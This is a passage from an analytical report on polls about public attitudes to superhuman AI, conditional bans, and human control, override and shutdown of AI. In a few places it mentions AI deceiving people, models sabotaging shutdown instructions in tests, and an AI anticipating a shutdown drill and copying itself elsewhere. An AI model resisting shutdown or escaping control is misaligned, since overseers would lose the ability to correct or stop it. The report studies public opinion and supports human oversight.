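High scorers were more cautious about superhuman AI, with 72% not bought in, compared with 64% of the moderate group and 49% of the low group. The bought-in shares were 13%, 15% and 23%, respectively. Extinction was a good reason not to build superhuman AI for 79% of high scorers and 48% of low scorers. High scorers also liked some of the benefits more. For example, 71% of them called creating abundance a good reason to build it, compared with 54% of low scorers.

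The Future of Life Institute says in its summary that people who know more about AI see both its upsides and downsides and demand tighter safeguards. This is accurate when knowledge is measured by the test scores, but the pattern is the opposite when people rate their own knowledge. Bryson Gillette reports that of those bought in to superhuman AI, 36% said they had advanced or expert knowledge, 42% used AI tools daily, and 22% worked in tech. Of those not bought in, 55% said they had no knowledge or only a basic understanding, and 27% had never used AI tools. An opponent of the Statement could therefore use the same report to argue that resistance to superhuman AI comes largely from people who haven't tried AI.

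Bryson Gillette notes the conflict and says that people who claim more experience with AI tend to have views similar to those of low scorers. This may be because many of them overrate themselves, or because daily users see AI helping them with ordinary work and so worry less, whatever they know about its capabilities.

The test may also favour people who are worried about AI. It counts deceiving humans and acting to avoid being shut down as things AI can already do. Just under half of respondents got the first right, and fewer got the second. People who follow news about AI risk are more likely to know about both, so they would score higher and also be more cautious. But these two items can't explain most of the gap, because even the highest scorers in the low group would need five more right answers to reach the high group.

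Careless answering could explain some of the remaining gap between high and low scorers. Someone who clicked at random would almost certainly land in the low group. If 5% of the sample did so, which is within the range Pew found for online opt-in sources, they would make up a third of the low scorers. If they also chose at random among the five positions and "not sure", only a third of them would pick one of the two cautious positions. About 57% of the other low scorers would then be cautious, rather than 49%, and the gap would shrink from 23 points to 15. The 5% is an assumption, but a 15-point gap would still be a real difference.

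It also isn't clear that knowledge causes the caution. Among high scorers, 47% were 55 or older, as were 45% of the people not bought in to superhuman AI. The people bought in were much younger, and two-thirds of them were men. Age or sex could account for part of the link, and Bryson Gillette doesn't compare high and low scorers of the same age. Politics probably matters less, since the people not bought in had about the same mix of ideologies as adults overall, though the people bought in leaned Republican.

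### What people expect to happen

In the survey, 67% of adults thought that someone would develop superhuman AI, 23% thought that technical obstacles or the government would prevent it, and 11% were unsure. For expert-level AI, 75% expected someone to develop it and 15% thought it would be prevented. Because 64% were against building superhuman AI now, at least 31% of adults (67% + 64% − 100%) opposed building it now but expected someone to develop it anyway.

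On the preference question, a person who would like superhuman AI never to exist but thinks it is coming might choose the conditional option because "never" seems unrealistic. The 30% would then understate how many people dislike the whole idea. Other people might pick "never" as a protest because they doubt that companies would wait for confirmation, and in that case the 30% would overstate it.

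The Future of Life Institute reports that 49% of respondents thought expert-level AI would arrive within two years, and the same share thought superhuman AI would arrive within five. In its summary, the institute also says that around half expected "advanced AI" to come "quickly with minimal safeguards". Bryson Gillette reports more precisely that half expected this of expert-level AI, while for superhuman AI it was only the most common answer.

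Respondents also rated how likely advanced AI was to cause significant harm to humanity if companies developed it without proper safeguards. On a scale from 0 to 100, about two-thirds chose 61 or higher, and half chose more than 80. These answers are less bleak than they look because the question assumed that proper safeguards were missing. Someone who put the risk at 90 without safeguards and at 5 with them would have a good reason to choose the conditional option.

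Expectations about superhuman AI seem to depend heavily on the question. Very few respondents to Bryson Gillette's poll said that superhuman AI would never arrive when asked for a date, but 23% chose prevention when the poll offered it as an outcome. In a YouGov survey of 1,770 adults from 23 to 27 October 2025, a much larger share, 61%, thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would keep improving but "never surpass human intelligence", according to Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day*.

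At face value, two-thirds of Americans expected superhuman AI in Bryson Gillette's poll at the start of October, while three-fifths expected AI never to surpass humans in YouGov's poll at the end of the month. The publicity around the Statement, which came out the day before YouGov started, is very unlikely to have made people more sceptical that superhuman AI was possible. The difference probably comes mostly from the questions. Bryson Gillette's respondents had read that large companies intended to build superhuman AI and had spent several minutes considering its effects, so its arrival may have seemed natural. YouGov's respondents judged a single statement about the future, which people can easily rate as "somewhat likely" along with several others that contradict it. The 67% is therefore best read as what people expect after thinking about superhuman AI as a serious project.

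### How FLI and the press reported the poll

In its press release, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) reported that 64% of respondents thought superintelligence should not be developed until there was scientific agreement that it was safe and controllable. Nearly half of that group, 30% of all respondents, said it should never be developed. These people also oppose developing it in the meantime, but "until" implies that the whole 64% would drop their objection once scientists agreed. FLI's longer summary is better because it adds "or should never be developed".

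The standard of proof also changed between the questionnaire and the press coverage. The conditional option required "confirming" that superhuman AI could be controlled and made safe. FLI's summary instead used the words "proven" and "scientific agreement". *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers'* (Nolan, 2025), in *Fortune*, then reported that 64% were against development until superintelligence was "provably" safe and controllable. Respondents who chose the conditional option might have accepted much less than a proof, such as a government inspector signing off on some tests.

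thezvi went a step further and described the poll as showing 64% agreement with the Statement itself. Respondents were not choosing whether to support the Statement, though. The option they saw did not mention scientific consensus or public buy-in, and some of the people who said "never" might refuse to sign a text that allows for superintelligence later.

Axios' *AI leaders push to pause superintelligence* also gives a figure of 64%, but for people who wanted an "immediate pause" on advanced AI development. That figure comes from a separate question in the same survey, about ways of governing AI, and matches the other 64% by coincidence. A reader who saw both articles would naturally assume that they described the same result. Transformer gave the most accurate account, correctly reporting separate figures for the two kinds of prohibition. It also disclosed that FLI, the pollster's client,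 donates to Transformer's publisher.

FLI's president, Max Tegmark, said in the press release that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence." He apparently got this number by subtracting from 100 the 5% who wanted superhuman AI as quickly as possible. The 95% therefore includes the 4% who gave no clear answer, the ambiguous 16%, whose views on speed are unknown, and the 11% who were content with normal business processes. Some of that 11% may have no objection to a race, since companies normally compete to get a product out first. Only the 64% who wanted superhuman AI delayed or never built clearly opposed a race, so the true figure is probably between 64% and 95%.

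FLI also described the 5% as the share who support the status quo of fast, unregulated development. But the 5% chose development "as quickly as possible," which is not the same as unregulated, and another question suggests that more than 5% would accept development without restrictions. Bryson Gillette found that 39% of low scorers on the knowledge test supported unrestricted development. Low scorers were 15% of the sample, so these supporters alone make up about 6% of all adults. Some of them may have been agreeing with whatever they read, since they could support several approaches at once. Even so, 5% is too low as an estimate of how many people would accept what companies are doing now.

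The Future of Life Institute wrote that, to its knowledge, this was the first large public survey specifically about American attitudes to developing artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. But in 2023 the AI Policy Institute and the Sentience Institute had both asked Americans about stopping such AI. *2024 State of AI UK* (2024) covers four nationally representative polls in the US and the UK and has a chapter on each of the two technologies. These earlier pollsters covered the technologies alongside other subjects, so FLI's claim is defensible only if "specifically" means that the whole questionnaire was about them. The choice it gave respondents between "never" and "only after confirming it can be controlled" does seem to be new.

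FLI had asked about superintelligence itself eight years earlier, in a web questionnaire that accompanied Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. Respondents said whether they wanted superintelligence and who should be in control if it arrived. *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) reports the first 14,866 responses. Anyone could take part, and many respondents had presumably read the book, so their answers are a poor guide to what Americans in general thought.

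## Would people accept superhuman AI once it was shown to be controllable?

In Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey, 30% of adults wanted a permanent prohibition on superhuman AI. Another 34% wanted a conditional prohibition but didn't say whether they would support building superhuman AI once developers had met the condition. Several pollsters asked about similar conditions in 2026. Others made people choose between a ban and an alternative policy, which roughly indicates how many supporters of a ban would accept something short of one.

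### Waiting until developers can control it

The AI Policy Institute polled 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. In its *AI Toplines* (2026), 82% agreed that AI companies should hold off on building "AI systems smarter than humans until they can demonstrate they can control them", 8% disagreed and 10% were not sure. Agreement was 84% among Democrats, 83% among Republicans and 79% among independents.

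According to its report on the survey, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute recruited these voters from online opt-in panels and gave less weight to people who failed attention checks. The published margin of error is 4.2 percentage points. The formula for a simple random sample would give 3.1, so the institute seems to have accounted for its weighting, which reduced the effective sample to about 540 people.

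Not all of the 82% would accept superhuman AI after a successful demonstration. People who want it never to exist also have good reason to agree with the statement, because disagreeing would seem to put them on the side of companies that want to build it now. If these permanent opponents were as common among the voters polled as among the adults in the 2025 survey, they would make up over a third of the 82%, leaving about half of all voters who would accept superhuman AI once it was shown to be controllable.

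The format probably raised the figure too. This was an agree/disagree question, and some people tend to agree with a statement whatever it says. In the published order, voters had also just read a statement that "there is a serious risk of losing control of these systems" and that Congress should address it. That statement presents the risk as a fact, which makes it fairly close to an "advocacy-push item", although the AI Policy Institute says that it used balanced framing and no such items.

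The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had asked about a stricter condition a few months earlier. In its *New Poll* (2026) of 1,004 likely voters on 19 and 20 February, 69% agreed and 9% disagreed with prohibiting superintelligence until it had strong public support and there was a "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it "safely and controllably". This wording nearly matches the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, so the poll measures support for the Statement better than FLI's earlier poll did.

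Agreement with FLI's item was 13 points lower than with the AI Policy Institute's, but disagreement was nearly the same (9% and 8%). The difference was mostly in the share of people who took neither side, which was 22% in FLI's sample and 10% in the institute's. Some voters may have hesitated over words like "prohibited" and "scientific consensus" without opposing the idea.

However, voters in the FLI poll also supported many other restrictions on AI. The Future of Life Institute gives figures for 19 principles, from labelling AI content to criminal penalties for executives, and between 69% and 85% of voters agreed with each. The prohibition on superintelligence had the lowest agreement, at 69%. Because agreement was high across all 19, some of the support for the prohibition may reflect a general willingness to endorse restrictions on AI.

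FLI also concludes from the result that the public isn't persuaded by claims that superintelligence is inevitable. The question doesn't support that conclusion, because people can want a prohibition and still expect it to fail, as many respondents to FLI's own 2025 survey apparently did.

Bryson Gillette left out the condition when it surveyed 1,000 registered voters at the end of September 2026. It defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building it. The 64% in the firm's 2025 survey included people who would accept superhuman AI on a condition. Some of them might not say they "oppose" it when asked without one, so the lower figure in 2026 isn't evidence that opposition fell.

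The same survey suggests that many people doubt developers could ever meet the condition. Mousicos reports that 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over superintelligent AI if companies built it. Someone who believes this and also wants companies to wait for proof of control is in practice asking them to wait a very long time. In the 2023 AIMS survey, 57% of those with an opinion expected humanity to be able to control "powerful" AI, but the two questions differ too much to show that confidence fell.

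### Standards, a ban or no regulation

In its June 2026 survey, the AI Policy Institute also had voters compare three policies, two at a time. For each of the three pairs, voters could choose either policy or answer "not sure."

Under "no regulation", AI systems "would not be subject to regulatory requirements", and users rather than producers would be responsible for any illegal activity.

Under "regulatory guardrails", the government would require companies to adopt "safety measures and security standards for their most advanced models". These would have to guard against extreme risks, such as people using AI to create bioweapons or AI "evading human control".

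A "ban" would make it illegal "for the time being" to build AI systems more powerful than existing ones. Companies could build them only "after more research has been conducted to prove that these systems would be safe".

The AI Policy Institute found that voters preferred standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, standards to a ban by 66% to 21%, and a ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%. Voters as a group therefore ranked standards first, a ban second and no regulation last.

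A group can have a ranking that few of its members share. In this case, 66% of voters preferred standards to a ban and 63% preferred a ban to no regulation, so at least 29% had both preferences (66 + 63 − 100). If their preferences were consistent, these voters ranked standards first, a ban second and no regulation last. This minimum is low because it counts everyone who was unsure as disagreeing. Among people who took a side, the shares were about 76% and 79%, so if the unsure would have divided the same way, at least 55% of voters held the full ranking.

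At most 21% of voters could have had a ban as their first choice, because anyone who did would have picked it over standards, and only 21% did. Yet 63% picked a ban over no regulation. So at least 42% of voters, or two-thirds of the ban's supporters in that pairing, picked a ban over no regulation but not over standards.

In both parties, support for a ban on more powerful AI depended on the alternative. When the alternative was no regulation, 73% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans preferred the ban, compared with 26% and 18% when the alternative was standards. A journalist could accurately report that most Republicans prefer a ban, or that fewer than one in five do, depending on which alternative they were offered.

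The institute made the same comparison for data centres, and support for a ban fell less. When the alternative was data centres with no AI-specific rules, 57% wanted to keep new ones out of their community. When the alternative included guardrails on AI, such as retraining or other support for workers, 38% still did. Support was a third lower with guardrails, compared with two-thirds lower for the ban on more powerful AI. People may object to a local data centre for reasons that AI guardrails don't address, such as its use of electricity and water. Guardrails apparently addressed more of their objections to more powerful AI.

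The 21% does not measure how many voters would ban superhuman AI, because the ban in the survey would have stopped every system more powerful than those of June 2026, including ones well below superhuman level. Voters who wanted more capable chatbots but not a superintelligence had no option that fitted, and could reasonably have chosen standards. The ban was also temporary, so it was not an ideal option for people who wanted a permanent one. The AI Policy Institute labels it "an outright ban" in its charts, although its text explains that it was temporary.

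The share choosing no regulation might also be too low. The institute says that the survey's central questions presented regulation "with the counterargument attached", but these three pairings include no counterarguments, such as the claim that regulation could slow down medical research or help China. The wording also makes the unregulated option less attractive by mentioning that AI companies would escape responsibility for illegal uses of their models.

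The order of the options is less of a concern. The toplines list the winning option second in all three pairings, which could have helped it a little if respondents saw the same order, but order alone would hardly produce leads of 45 points or more.

### Why voters preferred standards to a ban

The institute says support for the ban looks like "a refusal of the unregulated alternative more than a call for prohibition". The size of the drop supports this. If most of the 63% had been firmly committed to stopping more powerful AI, they would have kept supporting the ban when the institute offered them standards.

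However, the standards option was described as preventing AI from evading human control. A voter who believed this could expect both more powerful AI and human control, so choosing the ban would have meant giving up the new AI for no obvious gain. That voter might have chosen differently if told that the standards could fail.

Companies could well fail to meet the control standards, since nobody knows how to guarantee control. The AI Policy Institute notes that researchers have long treated reliable shutdown as an open problem, and that some leading models have sabotaged shutdown instructions in tests. If regulators enforced the standards strictly, companies couldn't legally build models without being able to stop them from evading control, so the standards would amount to a conditional prohibition. Voters wouldn't get the control that the option promised if enforcement were loose.

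Under both interpretations, people would abandon the ban when they could choose standards, so the three pairings don't show which interpretation is right. The institute's other question somewhat supports the second. Since 82% wanted companies not to build AI smarter than humans until they could show control, and 66% preferred standards to a ban, at least 48% of voters gave both answers. These people wanted a conditional prohibition on smarter-than-human AI but chose standards over a temporary ban on more powerful AI.

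The two answers are consistent if voters thought guardrails would provide the control they wanted. They could also have thought that "smarter than humans" was much further away than "more powerful than those currently in existence", or that a company can demonstrate control without proving safety. Some probably agreed with the first statement without much thought. The 66% does not establish that voters oppose making developers wait.

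Support for a ban over no regulation seems to have grown. When the institute offered a similar choice from 19 to 21 January 2025, 48% preferred to ban more powerful AI and 18% preferred no regulation, according to Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds*. By June 2026, support for the ban had risen 15 points, support for no regulation had barely changed, and the share who chose neither had fallen from 34% to 19%. The ban apparently gained support from people who had been undecided rather than from supporters of no regulation.

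Some of this growth could have come from improvements in AI. A ban on anything more powerful than existing systems would have frozen AI at a much lower level in January 2025 than in June 2026, so people would have given up less under the later ban. Someone who found the AI of 2025 disappointing but the AI of 2026 good enough could have moved from "not sure" to "ban" without becoming more worried.

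### Stopping or slowing down

Other pollsters asked in September 2026 whether AI development should stop. They asked about AI in general or "powerful" AI rather than superhuman AI, and they offered different alternatives to stopping.

In a Politico poll reported in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), Public First asked 2,064 US adults online from 13 to 15 September to weigh a pause against the benefits of continuing. Of these, 48% favoured a pause, 31% favoured continuing and 22% didn't know. Support for a pause was 58% on the left and 44% on the right, based on how people voted in 2024.

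The pause option gave an unusual reason for stopping. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, a Romanian report on the poll, says people could answer that AI was good enough now and development should pause to reduce risks, or that development should continue for significant further benefits. Someone who thinks AI is good enough has no particular need for development to resume, so this pause is closer to an indefinite stop than the AI Policy Institute's ban was, even though "pause" sounds milder than "ban".

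Public First asked the same question in Canada, Britain, France, Spain and Germany. Support for a pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain, while 30% to 40% in each country wanted to continue. Digi24 says a majority of adults in the US, Canada and Europe want a pause, but these figures show a majority only in Britain, and a narrow one. Still, in all six countries, more people supported a pause than continuing when they considered what they would be giving up.

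The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave Americans four options for the pace of AI development. Of those surveyed, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated, and 47% wanted them to slow down. Another 14% wanted the current pace and 5% wanted to speed up, according to an Arabic report, Elbalad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*. The poll surveyed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September and had a margin of error of 3.5 points, according to a Korean news report by 최, *미국인 81% "혁신보다 AI 안전 우선"…트럼프 '자율 규제'와 온도 차*.

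The table puts these results next to the AI Policy Institute's.

| Poll | Proposal to stop | Alternatives | Chose to stop | Chose an alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's | No regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Politico, September 2026 | Pause, because AI is good enough now | Continue for further benefits | 48% | 31% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Stop until safety can be evaluated | Slow down, keep the current pace or speed up | 30% | 66% |
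| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's | Mandatory standards | 21% | 66% |

Support for stopping falls from 63% to 21% as the alternatives become more cautious. The polls in the table also differ in their samples, their dates and what they proposed to stop, so the comparison isn't a proper experiment. Only the two AI Policy Institute rows keep the proposal almost constant. The news doesn't explain the lower shares in September. The Blaze notes that Public First did its fieldwork just as current and former Anthropic employees were warning that AI could kill everyone. Those warnings should have increased support for stopping.

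A YouGov poll for CBS News in the same week, from 16 to 18 September, led to a similar conclusion. It surveyed 2,051 US adults and had a margin of error of 2.5 points. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that very few people thought AI should be stopped completely and that they preferred to slow it down. Most worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, but most also thought the US needed AI to be competitive and had to develop it faster than China. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports a later poll by the Associated Press and the polling organisation NORC, in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slowly.

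People who want AI development to slow down, like the Britons who support halting "quick" development, may or may not accept superhuman AI in the end. CBS News' "stop AI altogether" is also so broad a proposal that someone who objects only to superhuman AI would reject it.

People also don't necessarily see stopping and regulating as alternatives unless a poll makes them choose. In the survey for the Future of Life Institute (2025), respondents could support more than one approach to advanced AI. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until someone had proved that it was safe, so more than a third must have supported both. Perhaps they wanted a pause first and regulated development afterwards, which is roughly what a conditional prohibition would involve.

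### A permanent ban on AI that resists shutdown

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new federal body had set safety rules. The polling firm Data for Progress polled more than 1,300 likely voters on the bill, and 68% supported it and 25% opposed it, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. Support was 72% among Democrats, 70% among independents and third-party voters, and 63% among Republicans.

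This is more than twice the 30% who said "never" in 2025, but it doesn't show that support for a permanent ban has doubled. Data for Progress asked about the whole package, so someone who mainly wanted the pause could accept the permanent ban along with it. Respondents couldn't choose a conditional ban instead.

The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines, according to Common Dreams, as AI that can surpass human cognition and resist human attempts to shut it down. If a system has to do both, a superhuman AI that couldn't resist shutdown would fall outside the ban, and a developer who could prove control might be free to build one once the pause had ended. A supporter of the ban who read it this way could hold the same view as someone who wants developers to wait until they can show control.

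### What would count as control?

The pollsters' conditions sound similar, but they would require quite different things.

| Question | What has to happen first | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, 2025 | Someone confirms that superhuman AI can be controlled and made safe | Not stated |
| Future of Life Institute, February 2026 | Scientists broadly agree that it can be developed safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it | Scientists and the public |
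| AI Policy Institute, June 2026, statement | Companies demonstrate that they can control AI smarter than humans | Not stated |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026, ban | Research proves that more powerful systems would be safe | Not stated |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | It becomes possible to evaluate the safety of powerful AI | Not stated |

Taken literally, Quinnipiac's condition is the weakest, because it would be met even if experts evaluated an AI's safety and found it extremely dangerous. Respondents presumably assumed that the AI would also have to pass the evaluation.

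"Demonstrate" and "prove" could mean anything from a good result in a company's own tests to a mathematical proof. Respondents to the AI Policy Institute's survey may have had medicines in mind, because an earlier question mentioned a safety review similar to the one for new drugs. In that question, 68% preferred a formal review to light-touch oversight. But regulators approve a drug after it has been tested on people, and they accept some side effects. Under the institute's condition, companies couldn't build the AI until they had demonstrated control, so they couldn't test the AI itself the way a trial tests a drug. They would have to rely on theory or on tests of weaker systems.

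"Control" is also ambiguous. It might mean that operators can switch the AI off, that the AI does what they ask, or that it couldn't escape. The AI Policy Institute distinguishes between three kinds of off switch: restricting access to the specialised hardware that advanced AI needs, limiting or withdrawing a model already in use, and cutting off a data centre's power or network. A company could run a drill to show that it can cut off a data centre. It would be much harder to show that a superhuman AI wouldn't anticipate the drill and copy itself elsewhere first.

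The institute's statement is also about control by companies, since "they" must demonstrate it. A company that could direct a superhuman AI perfectly would meet this condition even if nobody else had any say in what the AI did.

In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. Proof that superhuman AI could be controlled would help to reassure the 33%. It could make the 52% more worried, because an AI that reliably obeys its owner is more useful to an owner with bad intentions. These people might insist that superhuman AI be "safe" and still object to it after it was shown to be controllable.

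Respondents would also care about who had tested the AI. In the same poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so a company's announcement that its AI had passed the company's own test would probably persuade few of them. People seem to prefer outside testers. The polling firm Gallup found that 72% of Americans wanted independent experts to test the safety of AI systems before their release, and Quinnipiac found that 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. But both questions were about AI systems in general, and people who want independent experts to test AI might still not accept a superhuman AI that passed.

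None of these pollsters reports asking what evidence would be enough. The AI Policy Institute didn't ask the 82% whether they would support building AI smarter than humans after a successful demonstration, or who would have to carry out that demonstration. Some of them might say yes as soon as a government laboratory had approved the system. Others might ask for more evidence each time a company produced some, and in practice they would differ little from the people who said "never".

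Most of the conditions are ones that developers would meet once, before they build. People also appear to care whether AI remains under control afterwards. The Los Angeles Times reports that about 8 in 10 US adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI "stays" under human control. A single demonstration before construction wouldn't be enough to ensure that. Respondents rated protecting workers about as highly, so the result doesn't show that control is their main concern.

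## Do people want AI to act without human approval?

Most Americans want the government to make sure that AI stays under human control, but "control" can mean at least four powers. Humans can approve an AI's action before it happens, overrule a decision after the AI has made it, shut the system down, or choose which jobs to delegate to AI at all.

People can have some of these powers without the others. Suppose a city lets an AI run its traffic lights. The engineers chose to delegate the job, and they can overrule the AI at one junction or shut it down everywhere, but nobody approves each change from red to green. If they had only the off switch, they would have to either tolerate a mistake at one junction or shut down the whole system.

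Final control includes all of these powers except prior approval, so a person can be happy for AI to do most of its work without approval and still want humans to keep final control. The distinction would matter more with superhuman AI, because approving everything it did would be very slow, and approval might mean little if people couldn't follow its reasoning.

### Overruling AI and shutting it down

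Most of the polling is about the power to stop AI. *AI Principles* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), has the most detailed questions. It gives the topline results of FLI's February 2026 survey of 1,004 likely voters recruited through online panels. FLI weighted the answers by gender, race, education, age and 2024 vote. People who failed attention checks, including questions about made-up politicians and policies, counted for less. The published margin of error is 4.7 points, the same as for a simple random sample of about 435 people.

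Voters read two statements and chose the one they agreed with more. One began "AI must stay under human control". Under this statement, people would decide what to delegate, understand what the system was doing and stop it when needed. Powerful AI would have a dependable off switch, and its builders would be honest about what it could do. The other began "AI should run with more independence because speed and scale matter". It added that compulsory oversight slows progress and blocks useful systems, and that safety should come from good engineering, monitoring and fast fixes. Of these voters, 77% chose the statement for human control, 11% chose the one for more independence and 12% were not sure.

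A lead of 66 points is far too large to be due to chance. But voters read a case for independence based on speed and scale. It did not mention that an AI might make better decisions than its supervisors, or that the people able to shut it down might abuse that power. Someone who favours independence for one of those reasons may have felt that the second statement didn't match their view.

The statement for human control also combines several ideas, so a voter could choose it mainly to make companies honest. It covers delegation and shutdown but not approval before AI acts, so the 77% doesn't show how many people would require AI to ask for permission.

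Voters then rated a series of principles one at a time. Four of them bear on the powers of control.

| Principle | Strongly agree | Somewhat agree | Not sure | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity "must remain in control of AI", and people should decide whether AI makes decisions for them, and how | 67% | 16% | 14% | 4% |
| People should have both the right and the ability to "understand, guide, limit, and override" AI | 68% | 17% | 13% | 2% |
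| Powerful AI must have "mechanisms that allow human operators to promptly shut them down" | 69% | 14% | 14% | 3% |
| Developers must not design AI that can copy itself, resist shutdown, control weapons of mass destruction or "autonomously self-improve" | 62% | 14% | 18% | 6% |

In total, 85% of voters agreed that humans should be able to override AI, 83% that they should be able to shut it down, and 83% that they should choose what to delegate. At least 51% must have agreed with all three (85 + 83 + 83 − 200). The true share is probably much higher, because people who want one of these powers have little reason to reject the others.

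The shares of voters who strongly agreed with these three principles were within two points of each other, so the survey doesn't show that voters value one power more than another. Voters may not have distinguished between the three. They were less firm about whether to build superhuman AI at all, since only 45% strongly agreed with prohibiting superintelligence until scientists and the public support it.

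People can want AI to have more independence and still want a way to intervene. 11% of voters preferred independence in the forced choice, but only 2% disagreed that humans should be able to override AI. So at least 9% chose independence without rejecting human override. They may object to required supervision rather than to humans having the final say.

In its June 2026 survey of likely voters, the AI Policy Institute tested a simpler statement: "There should be a guaranteed 'off switch' for the most powerful AI systems." Of those polled, 86% agreed, 6% disagreed and 9% were not sure. Agreement was similar among Democrats (88%) and Republicans (83%). It was lower among voters aged 18 to 34, at 74%, although a figure for one age group is less precise.

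This statement is easy to agree with because it doesn't mention any trade-offs. Reliable shutdown is still an open problem, so supporters of a "guaranteed" off switch might have to choose between going without the most powerful systems and accepting a switch that could fail. In the same survey, 82% of voters wanted companies to demonstrate control before building AI smarter than humans, which suggests that many would rather wait. At least 68% must have supported both that condition and the off switch.

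Independent pollsters get similar figures, but they ask a vaguer question. In the AP-NORC poll, which the Los Angeles Times reported in October 2026, 8 in 10 adults rated human control of AI as highly important, including most Democrats and most Republicans. The question didn't specify any of the four powers, so respondents could have had any or none of them in mind.

The AP-NORC poll shows how control compares with other goals. About half of adults rated promoting technological innovation as highly important, and slightly fewer said the same of competing with China. Respondents rated each goal separately, so at least about 3 in 10 must have rated both control and innovation as highly important. A forced-choice question like FLI's would make these people choose between two goals they consider important.

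### AI that escapes or improves itself

In ControlAI's British poll of January 2025, 75% supported prohibiting AI that could break out of its environment. Such an AI might copy itself to computers humans can't reach, and they couldn't easily shut it down. The poll also found that 63% supported prohibiting AI that could "recursively self-improve", meaning it could design a better version of itself that could then do the same.

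If everyone in the sample answered both questions, at least 12% of Britons supported a ban on AI that could escape but not on AI that could improve itself. "Improve" sounds good, and people are used to software that gets better with updates, while it is harder to think of a benefit from an AI escaping.

FLI's survey can't show a difference of this kind, because it combined self-replication, self-improvement, resisting shutdown and weapons of mass destruction in a single question. A voter who would let AI improve itself but not launch nuclear missiles had to accept or reject the whole list. Many voters may have answered mainly on the basis of the weapons, so the 76% agreement is weak evidence of their views on the other three.

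The two surveys also differ in their wording on human approval. FLI's item rules out AI that can "autonomously" improve itself, which leaves room for AI that improves itself with a human's permission. The prohibition in ControlAI's item would cover any AI that could improve itself, with or without permission. Someone who would accept self-improvement if a person approved each new version could agree with FLI's item and oppose ControlAI's. This might explain some of the gap between 76% and 63%, although the surveys also took place in different countries and a year apart.

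### Approving decisions beforehand

The best evidence on prior approval comes from Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, which reports a survey of 5,154 US adults from 5 July to 1 August 2026. The survey covered decisions about individual people. Fewer than one in ten respondents would let AI make the final decision without human supervision on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or priority for a medical procedure. More would let AI assist while someone else made the final decision, including 34% for hiring and 26% for parole.

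Fewer than 10% of the survey's respondents chose letting AI decide alone. The online sample was not random, but its bias would have to be enormous for a majority of the population to favor that option.

Between 45% and 54% would keep AI out of these decisions altogether, even as a source of recommendations for a human to approve. The results clearly show that few people want AI to decide alone, but not that most want AI to propose and a human to approve. For hiring and parole, that arrangement had less support than excluding AI.

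King and Gavazzi (2026), in *Ohioans don't want AI to control us*, found a similar wish for supervision among people fairly comfortable with AI. They surveyed 501 Ohio adults from 14 April to 12 May 2026. Three-quarters used AI tools at least weekly, and 60% or more trusted AI at least a fair amount to be safe in areas such as health and financial recommendations. Even so, most thought AI should not make legal decisions, diagnose illnesses or teach without human supervision.

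When King and Gavazzi asked what would make AI safe and trustworthy, more than 70% named human oversight of critical decisions. Fewer named independent safety audits, transparency or privacy protections. The sample is small, comes from one state and includes many college graduates, so the exact figures may not hold nationally. The survey still shows that people can use AI every week, largely trust it and want someone to supervise it.

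"Supervision" is broader than approval, though. A doctor could supervise an AI by approving every diagnosis before the patient hears it, or by checking a sample of its diagnoses each month. With monthly checks, the AI would act without approval nearly all the time.

The military results are harder to interpret. The Quinnipiac University Poll surveyed 1,397 US adults by telephone from 19 to 23 March 2026, using random dialling, with a margin of error of 3.3 points. It found that 51% opposed the military using AI to select targets and 36% supported it. Generation Z opposed it by 69% to 24%, while the oldest generation supported it by 47% to 32%. The question didn't mention whether an officer would approve each target. Supporters may have assumed that one would, in which case they weren't endorsing AI that kills without permission.

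None of these results covers the small steps that AI takes during a longer job, such as sending an email, spending money or running a program. Someone who insists that humans decide on parole may not want to approve each email. People's answers about important decisions probably overstate how often they would want AI to stop and ask.

### Choosing what to delegate

The Future of Life Institute's principle on delegation requires humans to choose what they delegate to AI, but it doesn't limit how much. Humans could choose to delegate every decision and still satisfy it, so the 83% who agreed with it could want very different amounts of delegation.

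In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) report a Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 US adults from August 2024. In the survey, 63% thought AI would never earn enough of their trust to make important decisions for them, and 13% thought it would. About a quarter were unsure or didn't answer. Pew recruits its survey panel by random sampling, and the margin of error was 1.6 points.

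The AI experts whom McClain and colleagues surveyed were much more willing to delegate, and roughly half expected to trust AI with such decisions one day. But 57% of the experts also wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives, about the same as the public (55%).

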